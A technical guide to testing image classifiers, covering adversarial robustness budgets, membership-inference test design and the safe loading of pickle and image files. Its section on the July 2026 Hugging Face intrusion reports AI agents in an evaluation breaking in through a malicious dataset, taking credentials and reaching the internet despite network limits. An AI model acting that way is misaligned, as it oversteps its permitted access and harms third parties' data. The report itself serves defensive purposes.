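Some two-class networks output a single number s, where a positive value means "defect". AutoAttack expects one score per class, so the wrapper should return 0 for "no defect" and s for "defect", which gives the same probabilities. The wrapper must return the scores as they are before the network converts them to probabilities.

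Leaving out DLR probably changes the result little if the tester runs all three remaining attacks. In Croce and Hein's results for 46 published models, the best of those three always came within 2.6 percentage points of the full AutoAttack score. Relying on only one of them is much riskier, since the cross-entropy attack alone overestimated one model's robust accuracy by 89 points. In *Less is more*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues also found that shorter sequences of attacks often came close to the full set's results on four robust models. But Croce and Hein's models all had at least ten classes, so their figures are only indirect evidence for the factory.

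The mathematics of two classes gives a further reason not to worry much. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient is

−(1 − p_y) × ∇m,

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and ∇m is the gradient of the margin. Every smooth loss that depends only on the margin has a gradient along this same line, so a different loss would not give the attack a new direction. What the factory loses is DLR's protection against very large scores, which can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

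The tester can restore most of that protection by dividing both scores by the same constant, such as 10 or 100, before the attack. This leaves the classifier's answers unchanged but makes its probabilities less extreme. When Croce and Hein did this to a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients had almost all vanished, ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate result. The tester can also use the margin itself as the loss, because its gradient doesn't shrink as confidence grows.

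### Choosing the budget from the application

The budget of 8/255 is a convention for the CIFAR datasets, and tools use different values in its place. HEART's example uses 0.1 and Amulet's uses 0.01. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) notes that a suitable budget (ε) may vary greatly from task to task.

The factory's budget has an upper limit because no allowed change should alter the correct label. Suppose the faintest scratch it must catch is 10 brightness steps darker than the surrounding metal after resizing. With a budget of 5/255, an attacker can make the scratch vanish by lightening it 5 steps and darkening the metal 5 steps. No classifier could then find it, so the factory could not use a test at 8/255 to tell which classifier is better. Inspectors can check the limit by looking at altered pictures without knowing the original labels.

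If most pixels differ by up to 2 steps between repeated photographs of the same part, a budget below 2/255 covers less change than the camera produces on its own, so 2/255 is a sensible lower limit. The informative range for this factory is therefore about 2/255 to 4/255. The factory should report robust accuracy at several budgets in that range, because the choice of any single value is partly a matter of judgement.

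The budget also depends on who might attack. An employee with access to the image files could make small changes to every pixel. A supplier who wants to pass off faulty parts can only polish, paint or mark the metal, and no per-pixel ε describes those changes well. Carlini and colleagues say that per-pixel budgets are a highly limited model of real threats, but that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. If nobody has a reason to attack, the factory may learn more from testing with blur, dust and poor lighting.

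An attacker may want only one kind of error. The supplier gains when the classifier passes a scratched part, not when it rejects a sound one. Suppose 90% of the tested parts are sound, and the classifier withstands the attack on 85% of the sound parts but only 20% of the scratched ones. Overall robust accuracy is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 20% = 78.5%. The factory should report robust accuracy on scratched parts separately, because the overall figure hides the failure that matters most.

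Lorenz and colleagues argue instead that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because a simple detector can spot the altered images. Their detector, trained on the frequency patterns of images, missed none of the AutoAttack images made from CIFAR-10, but it missed 43% to 53% of the images from two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. On ImageNet pictures, a simpler version of the detector missed 29% of AutoAttack images at 32×32 pixels and 21% at 64×64, so Lorenz and colleagues doubt that results on small images carry over to larger ones.

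Their scores also imply that the CIFAR-10 detector wrongly flagged about 8% of unaltered pictures, which would be a nuisance on a production line. More importantly, they did not design the attacks to evade the detector. Carlini and colleagues think testing a defence against attackers who are unaware of it has very limited use. The detection results are a good reason to question 8/255 as a default, but they don't show that a factory with a detector would be safe.

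### Medical images and the case for importing data

The main reason to import data is that a good score on standard photographs may not carry over to the images the classifier will be used on. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) compares seven radiology datasets, with tasks such as detecting breast cancer in MRI scans, to four standard natural-image datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST). Every task had two classes, like the factory's.

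For each dataset they estimated the label sharpness, which measures how alike two images can be and still have different labels. With labels of 0 and 1, it is

K = max of 1 / ‖x_j − x_k‖₂ over all pairs with different labels,

so the closest such pair determines the value. Sharpness was typically about 2.5 times as high for the medical datasets. A cat and a lorry differ almost everywhere in the picture, but a small tumour can change the label of a scan that otherwise looks healthy. Konz and Mazurowski also proved that, with enough training data, a lower bound on the average change needed to fool a network shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

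They then trained six types of network on 500 to 1,750 images at a time and attacked them with a one-step method. The attack generally raised the loss more on datasets with sharper labels, and the medical classifiers were usually more vulnerable. At a budget of 1/255, the correlation between label sharpness and the rise in loss ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, depending on the network. At 8/255, the correlation was weaker, ranging from 0.18 to 0.58.

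This is moderate evidence that robustness results from standard datasets may be too optimistic for images whose classes differ in small details. The networks had no defences, the attack was weak, and eleven datasets are few for a correlation. Konz and Mazurowski caution that factors other than label sharpness may explain why networks generalise less well on medical images, and such factors could also explain the differences in robustness. They did not test whether the best defences on CIFAR-10 are also the best on scans.

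The factory's scratches resemble tumours more than the lorries in CIFAR-10, so its own photographs test its classifier better than CIFAR-10 does. The factory can estimate the label sharpness of its photographs from 1,000 of them in under a second, then compare the result with pairs of CIFAR-10 classes at the same image size and pixel scale. One pair of images determines the value, so a single duplicate with the wrong label can make the estimate useless. Someone should therefore check the closest pairs first.

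Errors in the set-up are harder to detect with imported data, because the factory's photographs have no published score to compare against. CIFAR-10 does have published scores, so it is still useful for checking the tool.

### A checking routine

The routine starts with a test whose answer is known and changes one thing at a time.

1. **Reproduce a published score.** Croce and Hein list a 2019 CIFAR-10 defence by Carmon and other researchers with 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy at 8/255. A wrong clean accuracy points to the loader, the pixel scale or the labels. If only the robust accuracy is wrong, the likely cause is the attack or its budget.
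2. **Check the reduced set of attacks.** For the same model, Croce and Hein report 61.74% for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 60.12% for FAB and 66.63% for Square Attack. The three together should therefore give a score between 59.53% and 60.12%, apart from small random differences. The factory should run this check with FAB's usual nine target classes and change to one only for its own data.
3. **Import the new pictures without an attack.** Clean accuracy for each class should match what the developers measured. The tester should also look at some pictures after all the transformations, with their class names.
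4. **Attack with a budget of zero.** Robust accuracy should equal clean accuracy exactly. If it is lower, the tool is altering the pictures in some other way, for example by clipping them.
5. **Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** The tester should measure the largest real pixel change at every budget.

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 1 can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label. Robust accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

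The table gives invented results for the factory's classifier, which has no defence. Only the pixel scale differs between the rows.

| Pixel scale during the attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (correct) | 78% | 52% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| Divided by 0.25 | 93% | 88% | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| 0 to 255 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 78% |

The third row is plainly wrong, because a budget of 1 still leaves 78% of the pictures correctly labelled. Raising the budget does not expose the error in the second row, because accuracy still falls to zero as it should. Measuring the pixels does expose it, because the largest change is only a quarter of the budget the user entered.

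If the actual changes to the images match the budget and accuracy still levels off above zero, the fault is probably in the attack. The gradient may have vanished because the scores are too large, which the tester can check by dividing the scores by a constant. The wrapper may also contain a step, such as rounding, that blocks the gradient. To check for this, the tester can see whether Square Attack breaks many images that the other attacks could not, which RobustBench also treats as a warning sign.

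## A privacy test whose members and non-members come from different sources

A membership inference test on imported images can indicate a leak where none exists, because the members and non-members may differ in ways unrelated to training. On CIFAR-10, the usual random split prevents this, because nothing in a picture shows which group it belongs to. People who import data have often trained their model on everything they had, so they have to take non-members from another source.

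In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a classifier on 4,000 scans from machine A. It later tests the classifier for leakage, using the training scans as members and 1,000 new scans from machine B as non-members. Machine B leaves a thin bright border around each picture, so the rule "no border means member" identifies every member and mislabels no non-members. Because the rule doesn't use the classifier, its success is not evidence of leakage.

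An attack can benefit from the difference between the two machines' scans even if it doesn't look for the border. The hospital never trained the classifier on machine B's scans, so the classifier's loss is probably higher on them than on machine A's, and an attack that takes low loss as a sign of membership gets most answers right. The hospital concludes that its classifier reveals which patients' scans were in its training data. But if the hospital gave the attack new scans from machine A, the attack would wrongly call many of those patients members.

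### Guessing membership without the model

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight datasets other researchers had built to test membership inference. For each, they wrote a blind baseline, a method that guesses membership without using the tested model. Most of these baselines were simple word counts or searches for dates. The table compares them with the best published attacks, which use the model. AUC is the probability that a method scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

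| Test set | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from before 2017 | Pages from 2023 on | True positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Pages from before March 2020 | Pages from after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
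| Preprints, extracts | Before July 2020 | August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Preprints, full text | Before March 2023 | March 2023 | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, one month each | February 2023 | March 2023 | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Web pictures with English captions | Web pictures with translated captions | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
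| Project Gutenberg | Old books added before February 2019 | Old books added later | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Das and colleagues name three causes of differences between members and non-members. The most obvious is time. On WikiMIA, checking whether a text mentions a date from 2023 or later identifies 52.3% of members. The second is imperfect replication. The two groups of Gutenberg books come from the same period, but the website had changed a link in its standard preface from ".htm" to ".html". The third is outliers, which can remain recognisable even when the groups match on average. LAION-MI's developers filtered its captions until the groups looked alike, but a few members still contained Russian letters or unusual spaces, which the translation program rarely or never produced.

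Three of the eight wins by blind methods are too narrow to mean much. Das and colleagues also had to rebuild some datasets that were not public. On Gutenberg, the blind method found only 16.6% of members from the text of the books alone, slightly fewer than the published attack. When a blind method does win, the test can't show whether the published attack learned anything from the model.

All eight datasets were built for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of text or pictures, not for image classifiers. The same reasoning applies to classifiers because it concerns only how testers choose the two groups. Whatever kind of model the hospital tests, Machine B's border distinguishes members from non-members, just as a date in a Wikipedia page does.

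### The same flaw in image tests

In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, Liang and You (2024) found a similar problem in tests of image generators. One earlier test used CelebA faces as members and faces from FFHQ, a different collection, as non-members. The best of three loss-based attacks found 50.2% of members at a false positive rate of 1.9%, while a blind image classifier found 99.3% at a rate of 0.9%.

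They also tested the generator Stable Diffusion v1.5, first with non-members from MS-COCO, a separate photo collection, and then with non-members from the same web collection as the members. One attack identified 34.2% of members in the first test and 1.2% in the second, both at false positive rates of about 1%. The model and attack were the same, so the choice of non-members produced almost the whole result. On the MS-COCO test, the blind classifier identified 90.0% of members but wrongly labeled 11.6% of non-members as members, so it did not clearly beat the attacks at low false positive rates.

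Privacy tests for models that answer questions about pictures have the same problem. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) checked a test that compared photographs used in training with photographs collected after training. A blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.82 for the best published attack on that benchmark. Miyamoto and colleagues then built a test with closely matched groups, on which ten attacks scored between 0.407 and 0.527.

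The near-chance results on matched data do not mean that the hospital's classifier is safe. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on about 600 million pictures and used each one roughly once. A hospital trains on a few thousand scans and repeats each one many times, which makes memorisation much more likely.

For image classifiers, the closest evidence comes from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), which tests CIFAR-10 models with non-members from CINIC-10. The plain loss attack had an AUC of 0.58 with matched non-members, but it looked strong with CINIC-10 non-members because the models were less confident about those images. It still found few members at low false positive rates, so the standard practice of measuring attacks at those rates gave some protection against this bias.

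### Two ways to build a blind baseline

The hospital can train a classifier to separate its members from its non-members without using the tested model. Miyamoto and colleagues recommend such a check before any membership test, and theirs needs little computation:

1. Collect equal numbers of members and non-members.
2. Convert each scan into a list of features with a general-purpose image network. Miyamoto and colleagues used one called DINOv2.
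3. Divide the scans into five parts, keeping each patient's scans together. Train a simple classifier on four parts to predict membership and score the fifth. Repeat until every part has served as the test.
4. Calculate the AUC and the true positive rate at the same false positive rate as in the attack.
5. Shuffle the membership labels 1,000 times and recalculate the AUC each time, to see how high it gets by chance.

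The classifier must be scored on scans it did not train on. On the matched Stable Diffusion pictures, Liang and You's blind classifier identified 99.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate when scored on its own training pictures. On new pictures, it identified 45.9% of members and mislabelled 39.4% of non-members as members, which is close to guessing.

The other form of blind baseline replaces the tested model with a substitute:

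1. Train a substitute model on data that contain none of the test's members or non-members.
2. Run exactly the same attack on it, with the original membership labels.
3. Compare the two scores. Neither group was in the substitute's training set, so a score away from 0.5, beyond chance variation, must come from differences between the groups.

Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, used this method to test whether a whole table had been in the training data of a model that makes predictions from tables. As the substitute, they used TabPFN-2.5, a model trained only on artificial tables. The results below are for an outside auditor who knows some non-members but no members.

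| Tested model | AUC, tested model | AUC, substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.652 | 0.442 | 0.210 |
| TabDPT | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.110 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.000 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.566 | 0.581 | −0.015 |

Without the substitute, Real-TabPFN-2.5 would seem to leak almost as much as TabDPT. With it, the apparent leak disappears.

The hospital's substitute should have the same design as its classifier and be trained on similar data, ideally another hospital's scans from the same type of machine. If the substitute were trained on scans from many machines, machine B's scans would differ less from its training data than from the tested classifier's. The comparison would then count some of the effect of the change in machine as leakage of individual scans.

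The blind classifier baseline estimates how much the pictures alone could reveal about membership, and the substitute baseline shows how much of that information a particular attack uses.

### Reading the difference

An invented calculation shows how the choice of machine can create or hide a leak. Suppose that membership scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that a leaky model raises the score of each training scan by 1 on average. Noisy pictures from machine B lower a scan's score by 1, and unusually clear ones raise it by 1. The AUC is

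Φ(d / √2),

where d is the average score of members minus that of non-members, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z.

| Tested model | Non-members | AUC, tested model | AUC, substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | Machine B, noisy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Leak | Machine A | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Leak | Machine B, noisy | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Leak | Machine B, clear | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

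A model that leaks and one that doesn't can both score 0.76. When machine B takes clearer pictures, the classifier is more confident about them, which cancels its extra confidence on the training scans and hides the leak completely. Wahdany and colleagues' results for SAP-RPT-1-OSS show a milder case. The substitute scored below 0.5, so the mismatch weakened the attack, and the score of 0.652 understated the evidence of leakage.

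The difference in AUC is more useful for detecting a leak than for measuring its size. The same leak produces a difference of 0.16 with noisy non-members and 0.26 with matched ones, because the AUC with noisy non-members is already high and has little room to rise.

Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024), in *PANORAMIA*, use a scale that avoids this compression. They train an image generator on some of the members and use its pictures as non-members. One classifier guesses membership from the picture alone, and another also gets the tested model's loss. With equal numbers of members and non-members, and ignoring sampling error, the estimated privacy loss (the ε of differential privacy) is

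ε = ln(P_a / (1 − P_a)) − ln(P_b / (1 − P_b)),

where P_a is the precision of the attack and P_b that of the baseline. If the baseline is right in 70% of its accusations and the attack in 80%, ε is about 0.54. On CIFAR-10, the method gave higher estimates for overfitted models, as it should.

Kazmi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is not a guaranteed minimum. If the baseline misses a difference between real and generated pictures, the attack may exploit it, and the formula will count the resulting advantage as leakage. The hospital faces the same risk if its blind classifier is weak. If the baseline is almost perfect, as it would be with machine B's border, an attack can hardly do better, so the test cannot measure leakage.

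Even a convincing difference does not show how often an attack would wrongly label a patient scanned on machine A as a member. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can evaluate how well an attack works in practice without properly sampled non-members. A blind baseline can reveal a bad test, but the hospital still needs non-members from machine A to measure the false positive rate.

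### Too few images for shadow models

Even with matched non-members, an owner with one small dataset may not have enough data, because the strongest attacks, such as LiRA, also need similar data to train shadow models. If the hospital trains each shadow model on a random 2,000 of its 4,000 scans, the shadow models will probably be less accurate than the tested model and a poor guide to how it treats unseen scans. Privacy risk is also high where data is scarce. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes small groups of hospital patients as a frequent cause of heavy memorisation.

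Even an attack without shadow models can need many scans. Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging*, attacked networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. Their best attack was right about membership 83% of the time, with members and non-members from the same source. They used 1,500 scans from each group to train the attack and 694 more from each to test it, and few hospitals could spare 2,194 scans as non-members.

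One way to reduce the computation is to train fewer shadow models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* introduces RMIA, an attack that divides the tested model's confidence in an image's label by a shadow model's, then compares this ratio with the same ratio for many other images. With one shadow model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had an AUC of 0.686, against 0.532 for a version of LiRA that also used one. With 127 shadow models, RMIA's AUC rose only to 0.717, but its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01% rose from 1.2% to 4.2%. A test with one shadow model can therefore still miss most of the members that an attacker with many more would find.

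Dodd and colleagues (October 2025) estimate LiRA's result from the tested model's losses, without shadow models. They find the loss that only 0.1% of members exceed, then calculate the share of non-members above it. Some images have a high loss unless the model trains on them, so they appear at the high end of the non-members' losses but not the members'. These are also the images that LiRA identifies most easily.

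A straight line through zero converts that share into a prediction of LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Across ten network designs and four datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-100), the typical error was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for predictions from the generalisation gap and 4.6 for predictions from RMIA with two shadow models. When Dodd and colleagues predicted the results for each dataset from the other three, the line's typical error rose to 6.4 points.

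This is accurate enough to distinguish a model that leaks 30% of its members from one that leaks 5%, but not one that leaks 3% from one that leaks nothing. With 1,000 members, a single scan with an unusually high loss also sets the threshold. The method assumes that members and non-members come from the same source. Noisy scans from machine B would add high losses among the non-members, so the hospital would predict a leak that LiRA might not find.

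In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (September 2026), Rita, Zhang and Tramèr use similar pictures instead of shadow models to estimate how confident a model would be about an image if it had not been trained on it. They measure the tested model's confidence on pictures that resemble the image, taken from the test set or generated with Stable Diffusion. The pictures must not resemble it too closely, because a model that has memorised an image is also unusually confident about near copies.

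In their strongest version, they measure confidence on the similar pictures with a copy of the model saved early in training, before it has memorised much. The model's owner can save such a copy, but an outside attacker usually can't get one. The table compares this version with a test based on loss alone and with LiRA. It gives their true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with and without the RelaxLoss defence.

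| Dataset and training | Loss alone | Similar pictures | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100, no defence | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| CINIC-10, no defence | 22.9% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-100, RelaxLoss | 72.7% | 84.6% | 98.3% |
| CINIC-10, RelaxLoss | 11.0% | 53.7% | 78.5% |

The rates are high because Rita and colleagues measured them on 500 deliberately mislabelled images, which a model has to memorise. They also tried 36 settings of the image generator and reported the best, which probably overstates the method's performance somewhat. On models trained with differential privacy, the method found far fewer members than LiRA did (2.5% compared with 12.2% on CIFAR-10).

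The hospital's main obstacle is finding similar pictures. Stable Diffusion may not produce realistic scans, and pictures from machine B would bring back the original mismatch.

### Choosing the non-members before training

The hospital can avoid the mismatch by setting aside non-members before it trains the classifier:

1. List all patients and assign each at random to the training group or the held-out group. All of a patient's scans stay together.
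2. Remove copies that appear in both groups.
3. Run the blind classifier on the two groups. Its AUC should be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher value points to a mistake in the split.
4. Train the model without using the held-out scans, even to choose settings or decide when to stop.
5. Run the attack, with the held-out scans as non-members.

If the hospital has scans from both machines, the random split will put a similar mix in each group. A blind baseline is then mainly a check on the procedure. Das and colleagues also recommend random splits for foundation models.

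Withholding scans for the audit leaves fewer for training. Kazmi and colleagues point out that such audits typically need to withhold more data than an ordinary test set contains, which makes the model less useful. But the test set can also supply the non-members, as it did in Gupta and colleagues' attack on their age-estimating networks. A hospital with 4,000 scans still can't spare the roughly 3,000 non-members needed to rule out a false positive rate above 0.1%, but with 800 it could measure a rate of about 1%.

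Testing with inserted records requires fewer images. Kazmi and colleagues describe a method by Steinke and other researchers in which the developer prepares a set of records and randomly includes or excludes each one before a single training run. Because the choice is random, no one can tell from a record itself whether it is a member. If training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, the expected share of correct guesses about membership is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

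Suppose a tester guesses that 100 inserted records are members and is right about 90 of them. A cautious 95% margin is √(ln 20 / 200), or 12 percentage points, so the underlying rate of correct guesses is probably at least 78%. Solving e^ε / (1 + e^ε) = 0.78 gives an ε of about 1.25. The tester can therefore reject a claim that training satisfies differential privacy with a smaller ε.

Records with wrong labels, like those that Rita and colleagues used, make the test more sensitive, but the result estimates the worst case rather than how much the model reveals about an ordinary patient. A hospital also shouldn't train a working diagnostic model on hundreds of wrong diagnoses. It can add them to the training data of a separate copy trained in the same way, but the result then describes the training method and only indirectly the model in use. Correctly labelled scans, included or left out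 at random, are safe to use in the real model and show what it reveals about ordinary patients.

If the hospital has already trained on every scan, it can no longer apply either design to that model. It can retrain on a random part of the data and test the new model, or collect new scans from machine A and use a blind baseline to check that they match the old ones. If neither is possible, it should report that it could not measure the leakage, because a score based on machine B's scans could be too high or too low.

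## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the safety of imported files

In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Anyone who tests a classifier on downloaded images faces a similar but smaller risk, because opening a file can sometimes run code hidden in it. Testers can also harm the people shown in the images by sending private pictures to an outside service or keeping results that identify a patient.

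### What happened at Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the malicious dataset caused code to run in the company's dataset-processing pipeline. The intruder then reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies the intruder as a group of AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation.

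The intruder moved through several clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face then closed the paths that let a dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the controls on its clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes later findings that the customer content the agents accessed consisted of five datasets, apparently connected with the challenges in their evaluation. The agents also read records of search queries. Customers may have suffered little harm because the agents were looking for answers to their own test. An intruder looking for medical images would have searched for other files.

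The intrusion required a file that could run code and a machine from which that code could reach something valuable. Testers can guard against both conditions.

### Loading scripts

A loading script is a small program that comes with a dataset and reads its files into memory. Running one gives a stranger's code the same access to the computer as the user has. Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* explains that the company's Datasets library blocks these scripts by default for security reasons, so users must turn on a setting to run them. Version 4.0.0 of the library dropped support for the scripts. Images and tables in common formats load without one, so a test of an image classifier rarely needs a script.

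Because of this precaution, some older datasets no longer load. A user of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, reported the problem in a forum thread (NelsonGc, in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*) and was told that nobody had yet had time to convert the dataset. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a thread about a language dataset, one respondent suggests either loading a converted copy or going back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. The converted copy is the better choice if the user trusts its publisher. The older version again allows scripts to run, and users who install it for one dataset may forget to remove it.

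If only a script can read the images, the tester can run the script once on an isolated machine and save the images as PNG files and the labels as a plain table. The tester then has to check that every image still has the right label.

### Pickle files

Pickle is a Python format that stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call functions, so opening a pickle file can run any code its maker chose. Python's official documentation, *pickle*, tells users never to open a pickle file that could have come from an untrusted source or been altered. It suggests formats such as JSON, a plain-text format, for untrusted data.

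Even CIFAR-10 comes as pickle files in its Python version, but Krizhevsky also offers a binary version of almost the same size. Each image in the binary version takes up one byte for the label and 3,072 for the pixels, so a file of 10,000 images must be exactly 30,730,000 bytes long. A program needs only a few lines of code to read these bytes as numbers, and it doesn't run any instructions from the file.

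People who prefer the pickle version can compare its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, with the one Krizhevsky publishes. A match means the download is the file he published. Torchvision, a widely used image library, includes the same checksum in its CIFAR-10 loader, as a copy on DagsHub shows. Imported data usually have no published checksum.

Scanning offers weaker protection. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a scanner that lists the functions each uploaded pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones, without running the file. The company acknowledges that it is not foolproof. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) presents a stricter tool that refuses every import not on an approved list. This stops dangerous functions that nobody has thought to ban, but a harmless file with an unusual import will fail to load until someone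 reviews it. *CWE-502*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), recommends pickle only where no text-based alternative exists.

Downloaded models need the same care, because PyTorch, which many of these tests use, saves model weights as pickle files by default. A model inversion test may load a target model, a face generator and a judge from three different sources. Hugging Face recommends safetensors, a simpler format for weights, and advises users to keep pickle files out of production systems. The tester may have to convert older models to safetensors first.

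The code that trains or tests a model can be malicious too. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) found that 93.3% of participants failed to notice malicious code that leaked private training data through the finished model.

### Flaws in image decoders

An image file can be made to exploit any faults in the software that decodes it, even though ordinary image files don't contain programs. Many Python tools open images with the Pillow library. Its security documentation lists memory corruption in its C code as a threat that could let an attacker run code.

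In February 2026 OSV, a vulnerability database, published the advisory *Pillow affected by out-of-bounds write when loading PSD images* (2026). A crafted Photoshop (PSD) file could make Pillow write data outside the memory set aside for it, a flaw the advisory rates 8.9 out of 10 for severity. The first fix missed a case, which the developers corrected in a later release, according to Pillow's *12.2.0* release notes. The release notes for Pillow's *12.3.0* (2026), from 1 July, list further fixes, including one for an EPS image that could keep the program running forever. Testers therefore need to keep installing updates, even though an update occasionally changes how a library resizes or decodes images, making new scores differ slightly from old ones.

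Image tests seldom need PSD or EPS files. Testers can set Pillow to accept only PNG and JPEG, which avoids the faults in the other decoders. OSV lists this setting as a workaround. Some risk remains, since a PNG file with very many text blocks can use up memory or processing time. Pillow's documentation also recommends limits on file size and on the time allowed for each request, though these will also block some large but harmless pictures.

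Converting images to a plain format can change the test. Medical scans often have 4,096 levels of brightness, and saving them as 8-bit PNG files leaves 256, so each group of 16 levels becomes one. A 16-bit PNG file keeps them all. JPEG compression also changes pixel values, sometimes by more than the 1 or 2 steps that an attacker is allowed to use in a strict robustness test. The tester should do the conversion on an isolated machine, because converting a suspicious file means opening it.

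### Altered labels and images

A file that is safe to open can still give a false result if someone has changed its contents. The effect can resemble an accidental import error, but someone who wants a particular score can choose changes that are hard to notice.

Suppose the supplier of the factory's defect classifier can edit the test labels. The classifier missed 20 of the 200 scratched parts, and the supplier relabels those 20 as "no defect". This changes 1% of the labels and raises clean accuracy only from 97.2% to 98.2%, which looks unremarkable. But the classifier catches all 180 parts still labelled as scratched, so it appears to catch every scratched part when it really catches 90% of them.

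Changing the images can work just as well. Replacing blurred photographs with clear ones raises robust accuracy without any false labels. In a privacy test, shuffling the lists of members and non-members would make even a strong membership inference attack seem no better than guessing.

The factory can record a checksum as soon as its staff have checked the labels, then compare it before every test. It should store the checksum away from the images, since anyone who can edit both can make them match. It should also use a modern type such as SHA-256 rather than MD5, the older type Krizhevsky uses, because an attacker can prepare two different files with the same MD5 checksum. Python's documentation suggests signing data with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can produce a valid signature. OpenSSF recommends checking for tampering even when the data come from a trusted source, because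 someone could change them on the way. These checks take little effort, but staff must record a new checksum or signature after every genuine correction.

A checksum can't show whether the original labels were correct. To check them, a second person can relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels. If 20 of the factory's 2,000 labels are wrong, a sample of 100 photographs has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 96% chance. The factory would have to pay an inspector for the extra work.

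### Isolating the machine

Any of these checks can miss hostile code, so the machine that opens the files should give an attacker nothing useful. The tester can use a separate computer, or a virtual machine that they delete afterwards, with no saved passwords or access keys and no network connection. The original images should stay somewhere the test program cannot change them.

This makes the work slower. The tester has to install the software in advance, carry files in and results out by hand, and do without rented processors. After the intrusion, OpenAI similarly accepted slower research, on a larger scale, when it introduced strict controls on its research infrastructure (OpenAI, 2026).

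Small exceptions can undermine isolation. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have network access only for installing software packages, but they still reached the internet. An ordinary malicious file is far less capable than those agents, but a tester can avoid the problem by installing the packages first and then disconnecting the machine completely. Even then, hostile code on the machine could change the score.

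### Sending private images to an outside service

A hospital that can't train hundreds of shadow models on its own computers may want to rent processors or use an online testing service, but this puts copies of its scans on systems it doesn't control. The Hugging Face intrusion began with one malicious dataset and reached datasets belonging to unrelated customers. Even if the hospital checks its own files perfectly, its scans could be exposed if the service opens someone else's malicious file.

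Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the scans. A company that handles them on its behalf is a processor. Article 28 allows the hospital to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection, and requires a contract that limits the processor to the hospital's documented instructions and provides for the deletion or return of the data when the service ends. The processor also needs the hospital's authorisation before it passes the scans to another company. If the processor uses the scans for its own purposes, such as improving its products, it becomes a controller for that use. Health data are subject to additional conditions.

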